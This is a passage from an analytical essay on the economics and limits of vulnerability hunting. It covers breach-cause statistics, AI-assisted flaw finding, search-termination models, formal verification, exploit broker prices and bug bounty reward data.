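This is ln(kE) / (kE) as a share of the expected loss. The share peaks at 1/e when kE equals e. The next table shows the best spending for a firm with an expected loss of $1 million.

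| Share of remaining risk that each $100,000 removes | Best spending | Share of the risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 100% |
| 10% | $50,000 | 95% |
| 24% | $368,000 | 36% |
| 50% | $279,000 | 14% |
| 90% | $136,000 | 4% |

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm spends nothing on security that is too ineffective to pay for itself, and spends the most when security is moderately effective. The firm never aims to remove all the risk. Gordon and Loeb also conclude that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than its most vulnerable information, which can be too expensive to defend.

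The limit depends on the strong assumptions that a firm makes a single decision, cares only about its average loss, and faces a fixed amount of harm if a breach occurs. Most importantly, each extra dollar must reduce the risk by less than the one before. People who favour endless search deny this when they argue that the last fix is worth the most. If a firm could remove the whole $1 million expected loss by closing one last gap for $900,000, it should pay, even though that is 90% of the loss. The limit therefore can't settle the argument by itself. It applies if the difficulty of finding flaws grows faster than the value of fixing them.

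The limit also counts only the spending firm's own losses. If a flaw in a company's software carried an expected loss of $100 million for its users but only $1 million for the company, the company would spend at most $368,000 on preventing it, which is sensible for the company but could be far too little for everyone else.

### How breaches begin

A company deciding whether to pay for another search also has to consider how often attackers need a software flaw, since they can instead log in with a stolen password or trick an employee into letting them in.

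Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecoms company's yearly report on data breaches, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Leaving aside accidents and misuse by insiders, 31% began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Without that change, the credentials figure would have been 16%. Attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more often than they exploited a flaw.

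Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of the 2025 cases in which investigators could identify how attackers got in. In the cloud cases that Mandiant investigated, however, the figure was only 6%, according to SecurityWeek. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* gives a much higher share for attacks on applications that customers run on its platform. Software flaws rose to 44.5% of those cases in the second half of 2025, while weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% in the first half to 27.2% in the second, according to TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting*.

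The security company Sophos disagrees with Verizon about the leading cause of attacks. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases, 67% of attacks succeeded because of a problem with identity, such as a stolen or guessed password, and only 16% because of an exploited flaw. IntelFusions' *Ransomware share of Talos IR cases climbs to 27%* (2026) reports more recent figures from Talos, Cisco's security group. In Talos's cases from the third quarter of 2026, phishing, which uses deceptive messages or calls, was only slightly ahead of exploited flaws.

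| Source | Exploited flaws | Stolen, guessed or weak credentials | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% | 13% | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting |
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | 9% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant's cloud cases | 6% | 16% | 23% by voice, 15% by email |
| TechRadar, on Google Cloud, late 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Sophos | 16% | 58% | 6% phishing |
| IntelFusions, on Talos, third quarter of 2026 | 33% | – | 37% phishing |

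The rows describe different victims. Sophos's cases come mostly from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos also records why an attack worked, while Verizon records the attacker's first step. Two criminal groups that specialise in deceiving people by phone strongly influence Mandiant's cloud figures. About a third is a fair estimate for large organisations in general, but an individual company could be well above or below it.

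If software flaws account for 31% of breaches, removing every flaw would prevent at most that share. A company with a 10% chance of a breach each year would cut that chance to about 7%, or by less if attackers switched to stolen passwords, as the card thieves switched to cash machines abroad. A company that has not yet secured its logins will often get more for its money by securing them than by paying for another audit.

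Searching for new flaws also wouldn't stop every attack that exploits a flaw. Google Cloud says the attackers it observed mainly used flaws that were already public. But the flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and more searching might have found those before the attackers did.

The share of attacks that begin with a flaw also seems to be rising. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that exploited external services, such as remote-access systems open to the internet, accounted for 28% of ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026, twice the share of the previous quarter. One quarter at one firm may not reflect a trend, but Verizon's figures also rose over a full year.

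A software maker faces a different choice from its customers. A browser maker can't stop its customers' employees from believing a caller who claims to be from the help desk. Of the causes in the table, it can do the most about flaws in its own code, so it may have good reason to keep searching for them long after its customers should have moved on to securing their passwords.

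## The case that flaws can be exhausted or designed out

In April 2026, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said that the search for vulnerabilities can end. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Firefox's engineers had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities that they found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

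### Why Mozilla expects to find them all

Firefox's engineers used to think it was unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for all but attackers with nearly unlimited budgets.

They changed their minds because Mythos Preview can find flaws by reasoning through source code. Fuzzing reaches some parts of Firefox much better than others. The best human researchers can find what fuzzers miss by reading the code, but they are scarce and the work is slow. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert effort on one neglected part of the code and expect no one else to be searching there. Mozilla reports that the model reads code for flaws as well as the best researchers, and that no type of flaw humans can find has proved too hard for it. If every flaw becomes easy to find, attackers lose the advantage they gained from patience.

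This would not be enough if each stronger model found stranger flaws. Mozilla doubts this will happen, because an elite researcher could have found every flaw the model found. Firefox's designers also built it in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how strange its flaws can be.

Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but that doesn't show that anyone can find them all. Anderson's million bugs were finite too, and Brian had no hope of finding every one. The evidence that anyone can find the last few is weaker. The engineers could examine only the flaws that the model found. Any flaws that neither the model nor the best researchers could find would be missing from both lists, and the lists would still match.

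Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, codebases may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The claim that flaws can be exhausted therefore depends on people keeping software understandable.

### From sparse to dense sampling

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, explains why a thorough search would favour defenders. Finding flaws used to take so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each examined only a little of the code, which he calls sparse sampling. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 2% of them. The defender has probably found none of the attacker's 20. Under dense sampling, a defender who found 95% of the flaws would leave the attacker with about one of those 20.

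But the attacker can use the same tools, and when both sides search faster, the attacker benefits at first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's race. In this example, both sides would have to find more than 98% of the flaws before the attacker was worse off than under sparse sampling. The defender would need to find a smaller share if both sides tended to find the same flaws, which Chauvin thinks likely when they use the same AI model.

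Fuzzing never led to dense sampling because it takes a lot of work to set up. Chauvin says many important codebases have very low coverage in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. An AI model needs much less setup, so defenders can run it on almost any code.

He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code people used it to review. He infers that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. His main reason is that nobody had looked for flaws in most of this code before. He also thinks that flaws are often easy to spot, even if hard to exploit, once somebody is looking for them and happens to read the right file.

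Chauvin makes exceptions for use-after-free errors, race conditions (in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The first exception matters a lot for browsers because use-after-free errors are so common in them. His guess could be right for the average project but too high for a browser.

Finding 70–80% of the flaws would also leave a lot for attackers. In the earlier example, where a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each, four to six flaws would remain and the attacker would get in 59–74% of the time. The remaining flaws are probably harder for him to find too. If his chance of finding each were only 5%, he would get in 19–26% of the time.

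### How long it takes to find the last flaw

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when a search for vulnerabilities will finish. It models attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that trick an AI assistant, but the mathematics applies equally to flaws in code.

The search proceeds in rounds. In every round, the team has a probability of at least e of finding each remaining flaw, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The team fixes each flaw it finds before the next round, and no later change undoes a fix.

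The chance that a particular flaw survives one round is then at most 1 − e, and the chance that it survives t rounds is at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of N flaws survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

P(any flaw survives t rounds) ≤ N(1 − e)^t.

This shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the search is certain to finish eventually. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance per round, 986 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler formula, ln(N/δ)/e, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. It gives 991 rounds.

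The next table shows how such a search would go if every flaw had exactly a 1% chance of turning up in each round.

| Rounds | Flaws left on average | Upper limit on the chance that any is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 69 | 500 | 100% |
| 229 | 100 | 100% |
| 458 | 10 | 100% |
| 688 | 1 | 99% |
| 986 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last ten flaws take longer to find than the first 990. The number of flaws affects the length of the search much less than e does. With 10,000 flaws instead of 1,000, the search would need 1,215 rounds, 23% more. If there were still 1,000 flaws but e were a tenth as large, it would need 9,899 rounds, about ten times the original number.

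Since e has to hold for every flaw, the flaw that is hardest to find determines its value. Suppose 999 flaws each have a 10% chance of being found in a round, and one has a 0.01% chance. After 94 rounds, the team can be 95% sure it has found all 999. To be 95% sure of having found the last one, it needs 29,956 rounds, or 82 years at one round a day. The team would find the 999 flaws in about three months, then probably find nothing for decades, and it couldn't tell whether it had finished.

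If a flaw has no chance of turning up, the theorem gives no guarantee. A fuzzer that detects crashes could run forever without finding a missing check on who may delete an account. Majumdar and Chavan therefore extend the theorem to teams that use several methods. Each method can miss some kinds of flaws, as long as every flaw can be found by at least one method that the team keeps using often enough.

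"Often enough" means that the chances of finding a flaw in each round add up to infinity. Suppose a team gradually loses interest, so that its chance of finding a certain flaw is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. These chances add up to infinity, and the chance that the flaw survives n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. If the team's effort fades faster, so that the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the flaw's chance of survival never falls below 1/2 even though the team never stops searching.

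The search goes much faster if one fix can block many attacks. Suppose 1,000 possible attacks belong to 100 families of ten, and each round tries one attack at random. Blocking all 1,000 takes 7,485 rounds on average if each fix blocks only the attack just tried, but 519 if it blocks the whole family.

### When the program keeps growing

The theorem assumes that nobody adds flaws. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender will still eventually block each attack, but may never have all of them blocked at once. Suppose developers add one flaw a month and the team always fixes the previous month's. No flaw lasts longer than a month, but an attacker always has one to use.

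Now suppose developers add ten flaws a month, and the team's search finds a quarter of the current stock each month. The stock settles at 40, because a quarter of 40 is ten. A program that began with 1,000 flaws would have about 70 after a year and 41 after two. Searching at the same rate would then keep the stock near 40, but if the team stopped, it would rise to about 160 a year later. This is a good reason to search every month, but a monthly audit with a fixed budget would be enough, so the search doesn't need to be open-ended.

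The defender can lower the stock of flaws by searching harder or by adding fewer. Finding half the stock each month, instead of a quarter, would reduce it to 20. If the team still found only a quarter each month but caught nine out of ten new flaws before release, one a month would get through and the stock would settle at four. Chauvin expects developers to use AI to catch flaws before release, so that new code ships largely free of vulnerabilities.

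The calculation understates the defender's problem, because no search finds a quarter of every kind of flaw each month. Suppose one of the ten new flaws each month is so well hidden that the search finds only 1% of such flaws a month. The hidden flaws would eventually build up to 100, while the other nine a month would level off at 36. A team could therefore see its count of ordinary flaws fall while flaws that only a very good attacker would find accumulate.

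Nobody knows whether AI will raise or lower the number of new flaws. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) describes programs that a user has an AI model write for one purpose and may then delete. In April 2026, Schneier found such programs generally full of vulnerabilities, both because the models wrote insecure code and because their users didn't understand security. He calls vulnerability-free code "an impossible goal" but thinks AI tools could remove every flaw that is easy to find. A lot of older software, especially in connected devices, has no security team to update it, so the number of flaws in it may not fall.

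### Deterring an attacker without finding every flaw

A defender who can't finish the search may still be able to make attackers give up. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game over a single flaw. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds the flaw if nobody has used it yet, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. If v is what access is worth to him per day, r is how fast a unit of effort finds the flaw and c is what that effort costs, he does not search at all when

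m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

In the numerical example, v is 4 and the other quantities start at 1, so the defender has to raise m × μ to 4 to deter the attacker completely. The defender can do this by searching four times as fast, repairing four times as fast, or doing both twice as fast. At the start, the attacker gets in half the time, and doubling m reduces this to 29%.

If better tools help both sides find flaws ten times faster, m and r in the formula both increase tenfold, and the attacker is no more tempted than before. But the game has only one flaw, whereas Paddy could use any of many, so this result is probably too optimistic for most programs.

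If searching and repairing are both expensive enough, deterrence costs more than it is worth, and the defender does best to accept some break-ins. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, so a real company can't use the model to determine whether it is in that position.

### Spring's argument that some flaws always remain

People who argue that flaws can be exhausted treat the flaws in a finished program as a fixed set. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that there are always more to find. He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Spring argues that a procedure for labelling every state of every program as secure or vulnerable cannot exist, because it would have to determine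 which states each program reaches and would therefore reveal whether the program stops.

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. Spring replies that a program connected to the internet can keep receiving input indefinitely. Even for an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a 78-digit number of possibilities too many to search.

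The conclusion goes further than this argument can support. A method that fails for some programs may still work for a particular one. A proof can also cover more cases than anyone could check one by one. For example, it is easy to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, though nobody has tested every pair. Spring accepts that verification tools can prove specific properties of specific systems in a similar way, but not every security property at once.

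His better argument is that what counts as a vulnerability depends on a security policy, and policies differ and change. Some organisations want anyone on the internet to be able to query their DNS server, a computer that looks up the addresses behind website names, while others consider this a vulnerability. A policy can also be incomplete, as when someone discovers that a program's response time leaks a secret, which nobody had thought to forbid. A program can therefore gain a flaw without its code changing, and a search can be complete only for the kinds of flaw people know to look for.

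Spring concludes that defenders should put more effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that keep working under attack. He also suggests designing file formats and network messages in languages limited enough that a program can always decide whether an input is valid. This removes a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find them.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

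Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea to the most common flaws in browsers. Their tools keep track of which memory is in use, a job that C and C++ leave to the programmer. If the chat company had written its sticker code in ordinary Rust, the code would not have compiled if the timer could use a sticker's address after the program had released the memory. Rust programmers can still bypass these checks in marked parts of the code.

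astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, says that memory-safety bugs account for 70% of all vulnerabilities. The figure is more plausible for large C and C++ programs than for software in general, much of which is already in memory-safe languages. For a program to which it does apply, a complete switch would reduce ten new flaws a month to three. With the same search as before, the stock would settle at 12 instead of 40, and nobody would have to search harder to keep it there.

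An attacker who can use any flaw would then need about 3.3 times as long to find one. Like the new compiler in Anderson's second escape, the switch only slows him down. Mozilla, an early builder and user of Rust, says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code and that Rust addresses only certain classes of vulnerability.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Formal verification can remove flaws from code without rewriting it in another language. Someone states a property of the program mathematically and writes a proof that it always holds. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest part, so defenders may be able to prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois has an interest in this claim because it sells this kind of work, but there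 is now good evidence that the proofs take much less work to produce than they used to.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem. The model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

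The team began with existing fuzzing tests from OSS-Fuzz, which can show only that the inputs tried so far caused no failure. They turned each test into a claim that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers put in the code). Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

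The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, far more than the 78 digits that Spring considers unsearchable. The proofs cover all of them because they reason about inputs in general. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

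The guarantee has precise limits.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What the 239 tests run | The rest of each library |
| Inputs | Under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Processor | Programs compiled for RISC-V chips | The same code compiled for other chips |
| Timing | One thread of work at a time | Race conditions between threads |
| Surroundings | A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Ways in which a real system differs from the model |
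| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |

The first row may matter most. Chauvin says many important codebases have very low coverage in OSS-Fuzz, so a proof based on those tests can leave most of the code untouched. The limit to RISC-V chips also matters, because most servers and many personal computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. That limit may not last long, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof to cover an x86 Linux program from start to finish.

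The last row leaves out logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave, such as by not checking who may delete an account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that the program never crashes would usually not rule them out either. Defenders still have to search for these flaws, and of the four ways Anthropic's researchers tried to find them with AI models, the simplest worked best.

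A proof can cover logic bugs if somebody writes down exactly what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a tool for compressing data, follows the published standard for its format. This is a much stronger result than a proof that it never crashes. But most programs have no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing the program and its correct behaviour. An error in either description leaves a gap that the proof checker can't detect.

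Flaws can also be in the software that a verified program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code a program needs to run.

Within these limits, a proof has a clear end, unlike a search for flaws. Once the checker accepts the proof, the team can stop looking for that kind of failure in that version of the code. If the developers change the code, someone has to update the proof, but the team knows exactly what work remains, so verification is a bounded task even for software that never stops changing. Attackers could still use what Schneier calls loopholes, things the system allows but its designers never anticipated. A proof won't rule those out if the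 people who wrote the specification didn't anticipate them either.

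## Do brokers and bug bounties pay more for each further flaw?

Most software has no such proof, and buyers pay millions of dollars for ways to break into it. A better exploit sells for much more, but that doesn't mean a searcher earns more for each further flaw.

### What brokers advertise

Brokers once kept their prices secret. In November 2015, Zerodium, a broker founded that July, published a price list for exploits against various products. Paganini (2015), in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*, called it one of the fullest views yet of the trade. Zerodium's top price for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 in September 2015 to $1.5 million in 2016, according to SecurityWeek. By September 2019, it offered $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain, the first time it had paid more for Android than for the iPhone, according to Security Affairs.

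Other brokers offered more. In September 2023, Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a chain of exploits that would take over an iPhone or Android phone. SecurityWeek describes this as an increase from $200,000, while Zetter (2025), in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, says prices ranged from $200,000 to $20 million. 9to5Mac, citing TechCrunch, says the war in Ukraine and sanctions may have inflated Russian prices, because both discourage people from dealing with a Russian company. In 2024, Crowdfense offered up to $9 million, three times its top price in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

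Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compiles public price lists as of early 2026. The table shows some of Crowdfense's prices. A zero-click attack works without the victim doing anything, while a one-click attack needs the victim to do something, such as open a link.

| Exploit | Price |
|---|---|
| Running code on a D-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 |
| Running code on a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |
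| Going from limited to full access on Windows | $100,000 |
| Full chain against Firefox on a desktop | $300,000 |
| Running code through Word or Excel | $500,000 |
| Full chain against Chrome on a desktop | $1.5 million |
| One-click full chain against Chrome on a phone | $2–3 million |
| Zero-click full chain against Android | $5 million |
| Zero-click full chain against the iPhone | $5–7 million |

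An iPhone chain costs at least 100 times as much as a router exploit. For that price, the buyer expects an exploit that no one else has and that takes control of the phone every time. Zerodium's 2016 prices applied only to "fully functional/reliable" exploits. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense reserved its 2024 prices for full chains or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities". It priced partial chains case by case, in proportion to the whole.

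An exploit's price depends little on how many flaws it uses. Crowdfense pays five times as much for a desktop exploit chain against Chrome as for one against Firefox. In 2024, a chain of nine flaws that led through a home router to a storage device won $100,000, or about $11,000 per flaw, at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. Two years earlier, Google paid $605,000, or $121,000 per flaw, for a five-flaw Android chain, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*.

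Flaws can still be worth more together than apart. At the same contest, an exploit for a router or a storage device alone won at most $25,000, so two separate exploits would have earned at most $50,000, half the prize for the chain. The reward is convex only for flaws that can be chained together. Once the chain worked, another flaw in the router would have added little beyond a backup.

Brokers' price lists imply a flat price for each exploit that can't be combined with others, until the broker has enough. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million, which would have bought only three exploit chains at $9 million each. An intelligence agency that can already break into iPhones would want a second method in case Apple fixed the first, but a tenth would be much less useful. In 2019, Zerodium reduced its price for one-click iPhone attacks, citing "market trends", which would make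 sense if sellers were offering it plenty of them.

A higher price may also just cover more work. Zerodium's top price for Android rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019. According to an explanation quoted by Security Affairs, Google and Samsung had made Android exploit chains very hard and slow to develop. If a chain took 12.5 times as much work as in 2016, sellers earned no more per week of work.

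Price is also a poor guide to harm. Trend Micro argues that exploits for routers and firewalls are too cheap for the access they provide, since attackers have used a single exploit against hundreds of victims. Trend Micro runs a bounty that competes with the brokers, so it has an interest in how people see their prices. But if it is right, a defender who searched only for the most expensive kinds of flaw would miss some of the most harmful ones.

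### What sellers receive

Advertised prices are usually maximums, and a price list is also an advertisement. After Zerodium was reported to have paid $1 million for an iPhone hack, Schneier (2015) wrote in *$1M Bounty for iPhone Hack* that the report might be true or a publicity stunt.

Sellers also have to wait for part of their money. According to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018), brokers typically pay half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody else has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter after another 30 days on the same condition. Suppose the price is $1 million and there is a 20% chance each month that somebody else discovers the flaw. The seller then gets $500,000 at once and, on average, $200,000 after a month and $160,000 after two, for a total of $860,000.

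Few exploit sales are public. A 2015 leak of emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold hacking software, provided one of the first detailed records. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, reports that many exploit sellers would deal only with governments, so the company had to buy mainly from small, unestablished suppliers. The price of an exploit therefore depends partly on which buyers the seller will accept. The Register adds that several governments paid Hacking Team a yearly fee for access to its database of vulnerabilities, and that the Czech fee was more than €80,000. Customers with such a subscription don't pay separately for each flaw.

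In a more recent case described in American court papers, Peter Williams, an executive at the exploit maker Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker, which SecurityWeek identifies as Operation Zero. Zetter reports contracts for about $240,000, $2 million and $500,000. The $500,000 contract consisted of $300,000 followed by two payments of $100,000, much like the instalments The Register describes. The $2 million contract was in line with a price the broker had advertised, so at least some advertised prices match what brokers agree to pay.

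But Williams received only $1.3 million from contracts worth up to $4 million in total, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is about $160,000 per component. The FBI caught him before the last instalment was due, which may explain part of the gap. His profits also don't show what it costs to find a flaw, because he stole the exploits. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million, about 27 times what he received.

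Price lists and contracts leave out searches that found nothing. A team that cost $1.5 million a year and had a one-in-four chance each year of producing a chain worth $5 million would lose $250,000 a year on average. XBOW's Chrome chain earned about six times what it cost in model charges, but whether such work is usually profitable also depends on how often similar projects fail.

### Ten bugs in one programme or in many

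Bounty records are better evidence because they show how rewards change as the number of flaws grows. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. The data run from December 2013, when the platform's first programmes began, to February 2016.

In one study of bug bounties, the total reward a researcher had earned in a programme after finding k bugs grew, on average, as k^1.40. An exponent of 1 would mean the same payment for every bug. A higher exponent makes the reward convex, meaning that each further bug pays more. On this curve, a researcher's tenth bug pays about 3.4 times as much as the first.

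But few researchers find ten bugs in one programme. The frequency of reaching k bugs fell as k^−1.85. Maillart and colleagues multiply the total reward by this frequency to get an expected payoff:

k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45.

They then repeated the calculation with each researcher's bugs from all programmes combined. The total reward grew more slowly, as k^1.24, but the frequency fell only as k^−1.05, so the expected payoff rose as k^0.19. The table gives the results for ten bugs relative to those for one bug.

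| At k = 10 | One programme | All programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 25.1 | 17.4 |
| Frequency of getting that far | 0.014 | 0.089 |
| Expected payoff | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers have little incentive to explore one programme in depth but good reason to keep searching across many. They suggest that each researcher brings particular skills and ways of thinking to a programme. Once researchers have found the flaws these help them find, finding more gets much harder, and the same skills may be more useful on somebody else's software.

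The expected payoff in the table counts the total reward only for researchers who reach k, but a researcher who stops at nine bugs keeps nine rewards. A more useful measure is how much the tenth bug adds to a new researcher's expected earnings, which is the tenth reward multiplied by the chance of getting that far. Within one programme, the tenth bug adds about 5% as much as the first, and across all programmes about 19%. So each further bug adds less to a newcomer's expected earnings, even across programmes, where the table's expected payoff rises.

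On the same curve, only 28% of researchers who find one bug in a programme find a second, but 82% of those who find nine find a tenth, probably because they are unusually good at finding bugs. The tenth also pays well, so these researchers should probably continue unless it takes too long to find. They may also have earned more than average for their first bug, in which case some of the apparent rise in rewards comes from comparing different people rather than from later bugs paying more.

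### When a rising reward is enough

Maillart and colleagues use a simple model to explain how convex rewards affect earnings. After each bug, a researcher has a probability β of finding another, and each reward is Λ times the one before. The chance of finding k further bugs is β^k, and the reward for the last of them is Λ^k times the reward for the starting bug.

If Λ is less than 1, very high earnings almost never occur. If it is exactly 1, earnings follow an exponential distribution, in which each extra $1,000 reduces the number of people who earn that much by the same fraction. If Λ is greater than 1, they follow a power law, in which each doubling of earnings does so. Very high earnings are still rare under a power law, but much less so. To earn about x times the first reward, a researcher needs roughly ln x / ln Λ bugs. The chance of finding that many is about x^(−μ), where

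μ = |ln β| / ln Λ.

Convex rewards can therefore make a few people rich without making it worthwhile for most people to keep searching. Viewed from the start of the search, each further bug adds βΛ times as much to expected earnings as the one before. If β is 0.5 and Λ is 1.5, the reward is convex and earnings follow a power law, but each further bug adds only 75% as much as the last. Λ would have to reach 2 for the additions to stop shrinking.

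The case with β = 0.5 and Λ = 2 is the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands on tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the previous one but half as likely, so each one adds $1 to the expected winnings. The total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

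Unlike the coin tosser, a bug hunter has costs at every step. A fixed charge of $1 per toss would hardly matter, because the game lasts only two tosses on average. But if each toss cost as much as the prize it could win, every possible toss would add $1 in expected winnings and $2 in expected costs, so nobody should play.

Whether to keep searching therefore depends on how quickly both search costs and rewards rise. Maillart and colleagues leave out these costs because their data contain no good measure of them, so their exponents describe income rather than profit. Fuzzing experiments measure the cost of further discoveries more directly.

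For a company that runs a bounty, the total it pays grows as k^1.27, where k is the number of bugs, so the average price of its first 100 bugs is about 3.5 times the price of the first. Maillart and colleagues question whether companies can sustain this increase in the long run. Discoveries usually peak within weeks of a programme's launch, then fall in proportion to t^−0.40, where t is the time since launch. The weekly rate after 100 weeks is therefore about 16% of the rate in the first. If this slow decline continued, the second 100 weeks would still bring about half as many bugs as the first 100.

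Across the programmes, the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had 2.14 times as many bugs. This may be partly because programmes with many bugs to find probably attract more researchers. In the regressions, each new programme reduced reports to existing ones by between one and two a month. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to spend more on recruiting new researchers than on keeping the old ones. By recruiting, a company can continue a search for years even if most researchers leave after one or two finds.

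### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who are researchers at Google, used the company's private records to test whether higher rewards bring in more flaws (*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025). In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty for its own products. Those rewards had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw would have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

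From January 2023 to December 2024, the period the study covers, 487 researchers found 957 separate vulnerabilities through this bounty. For comparison, the study includes 367 vulnerabilities from two Google bounties whose rewards hadn't changed, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software. Wang and colleagues excluded bugs from special events and grants. Elasticity in the next table is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward.

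| | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 37 | 50 | – | – | 0.21 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 |
| Bounties with unchanged rewards | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.14 |

Higher rewards had a small effect on the total number of bugs Google received. With an elasticity of 0.21, doubling the average reward would bring 21% more bugs, but Google would pay twice as much for the bugs it would have received anyway. Each extra bug would therefore cost nearly seven times the original average reward.

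The effect on Tier 0 was much larger. Google spent about $53,000 more a month on these bugs and received three more, so each extra one cost about $17,600. This is close to the average new reward because Google had received few Tier 0 bugs before, so paying more for them added little to its spending. The average new reward was only a sixth of the new maximum.

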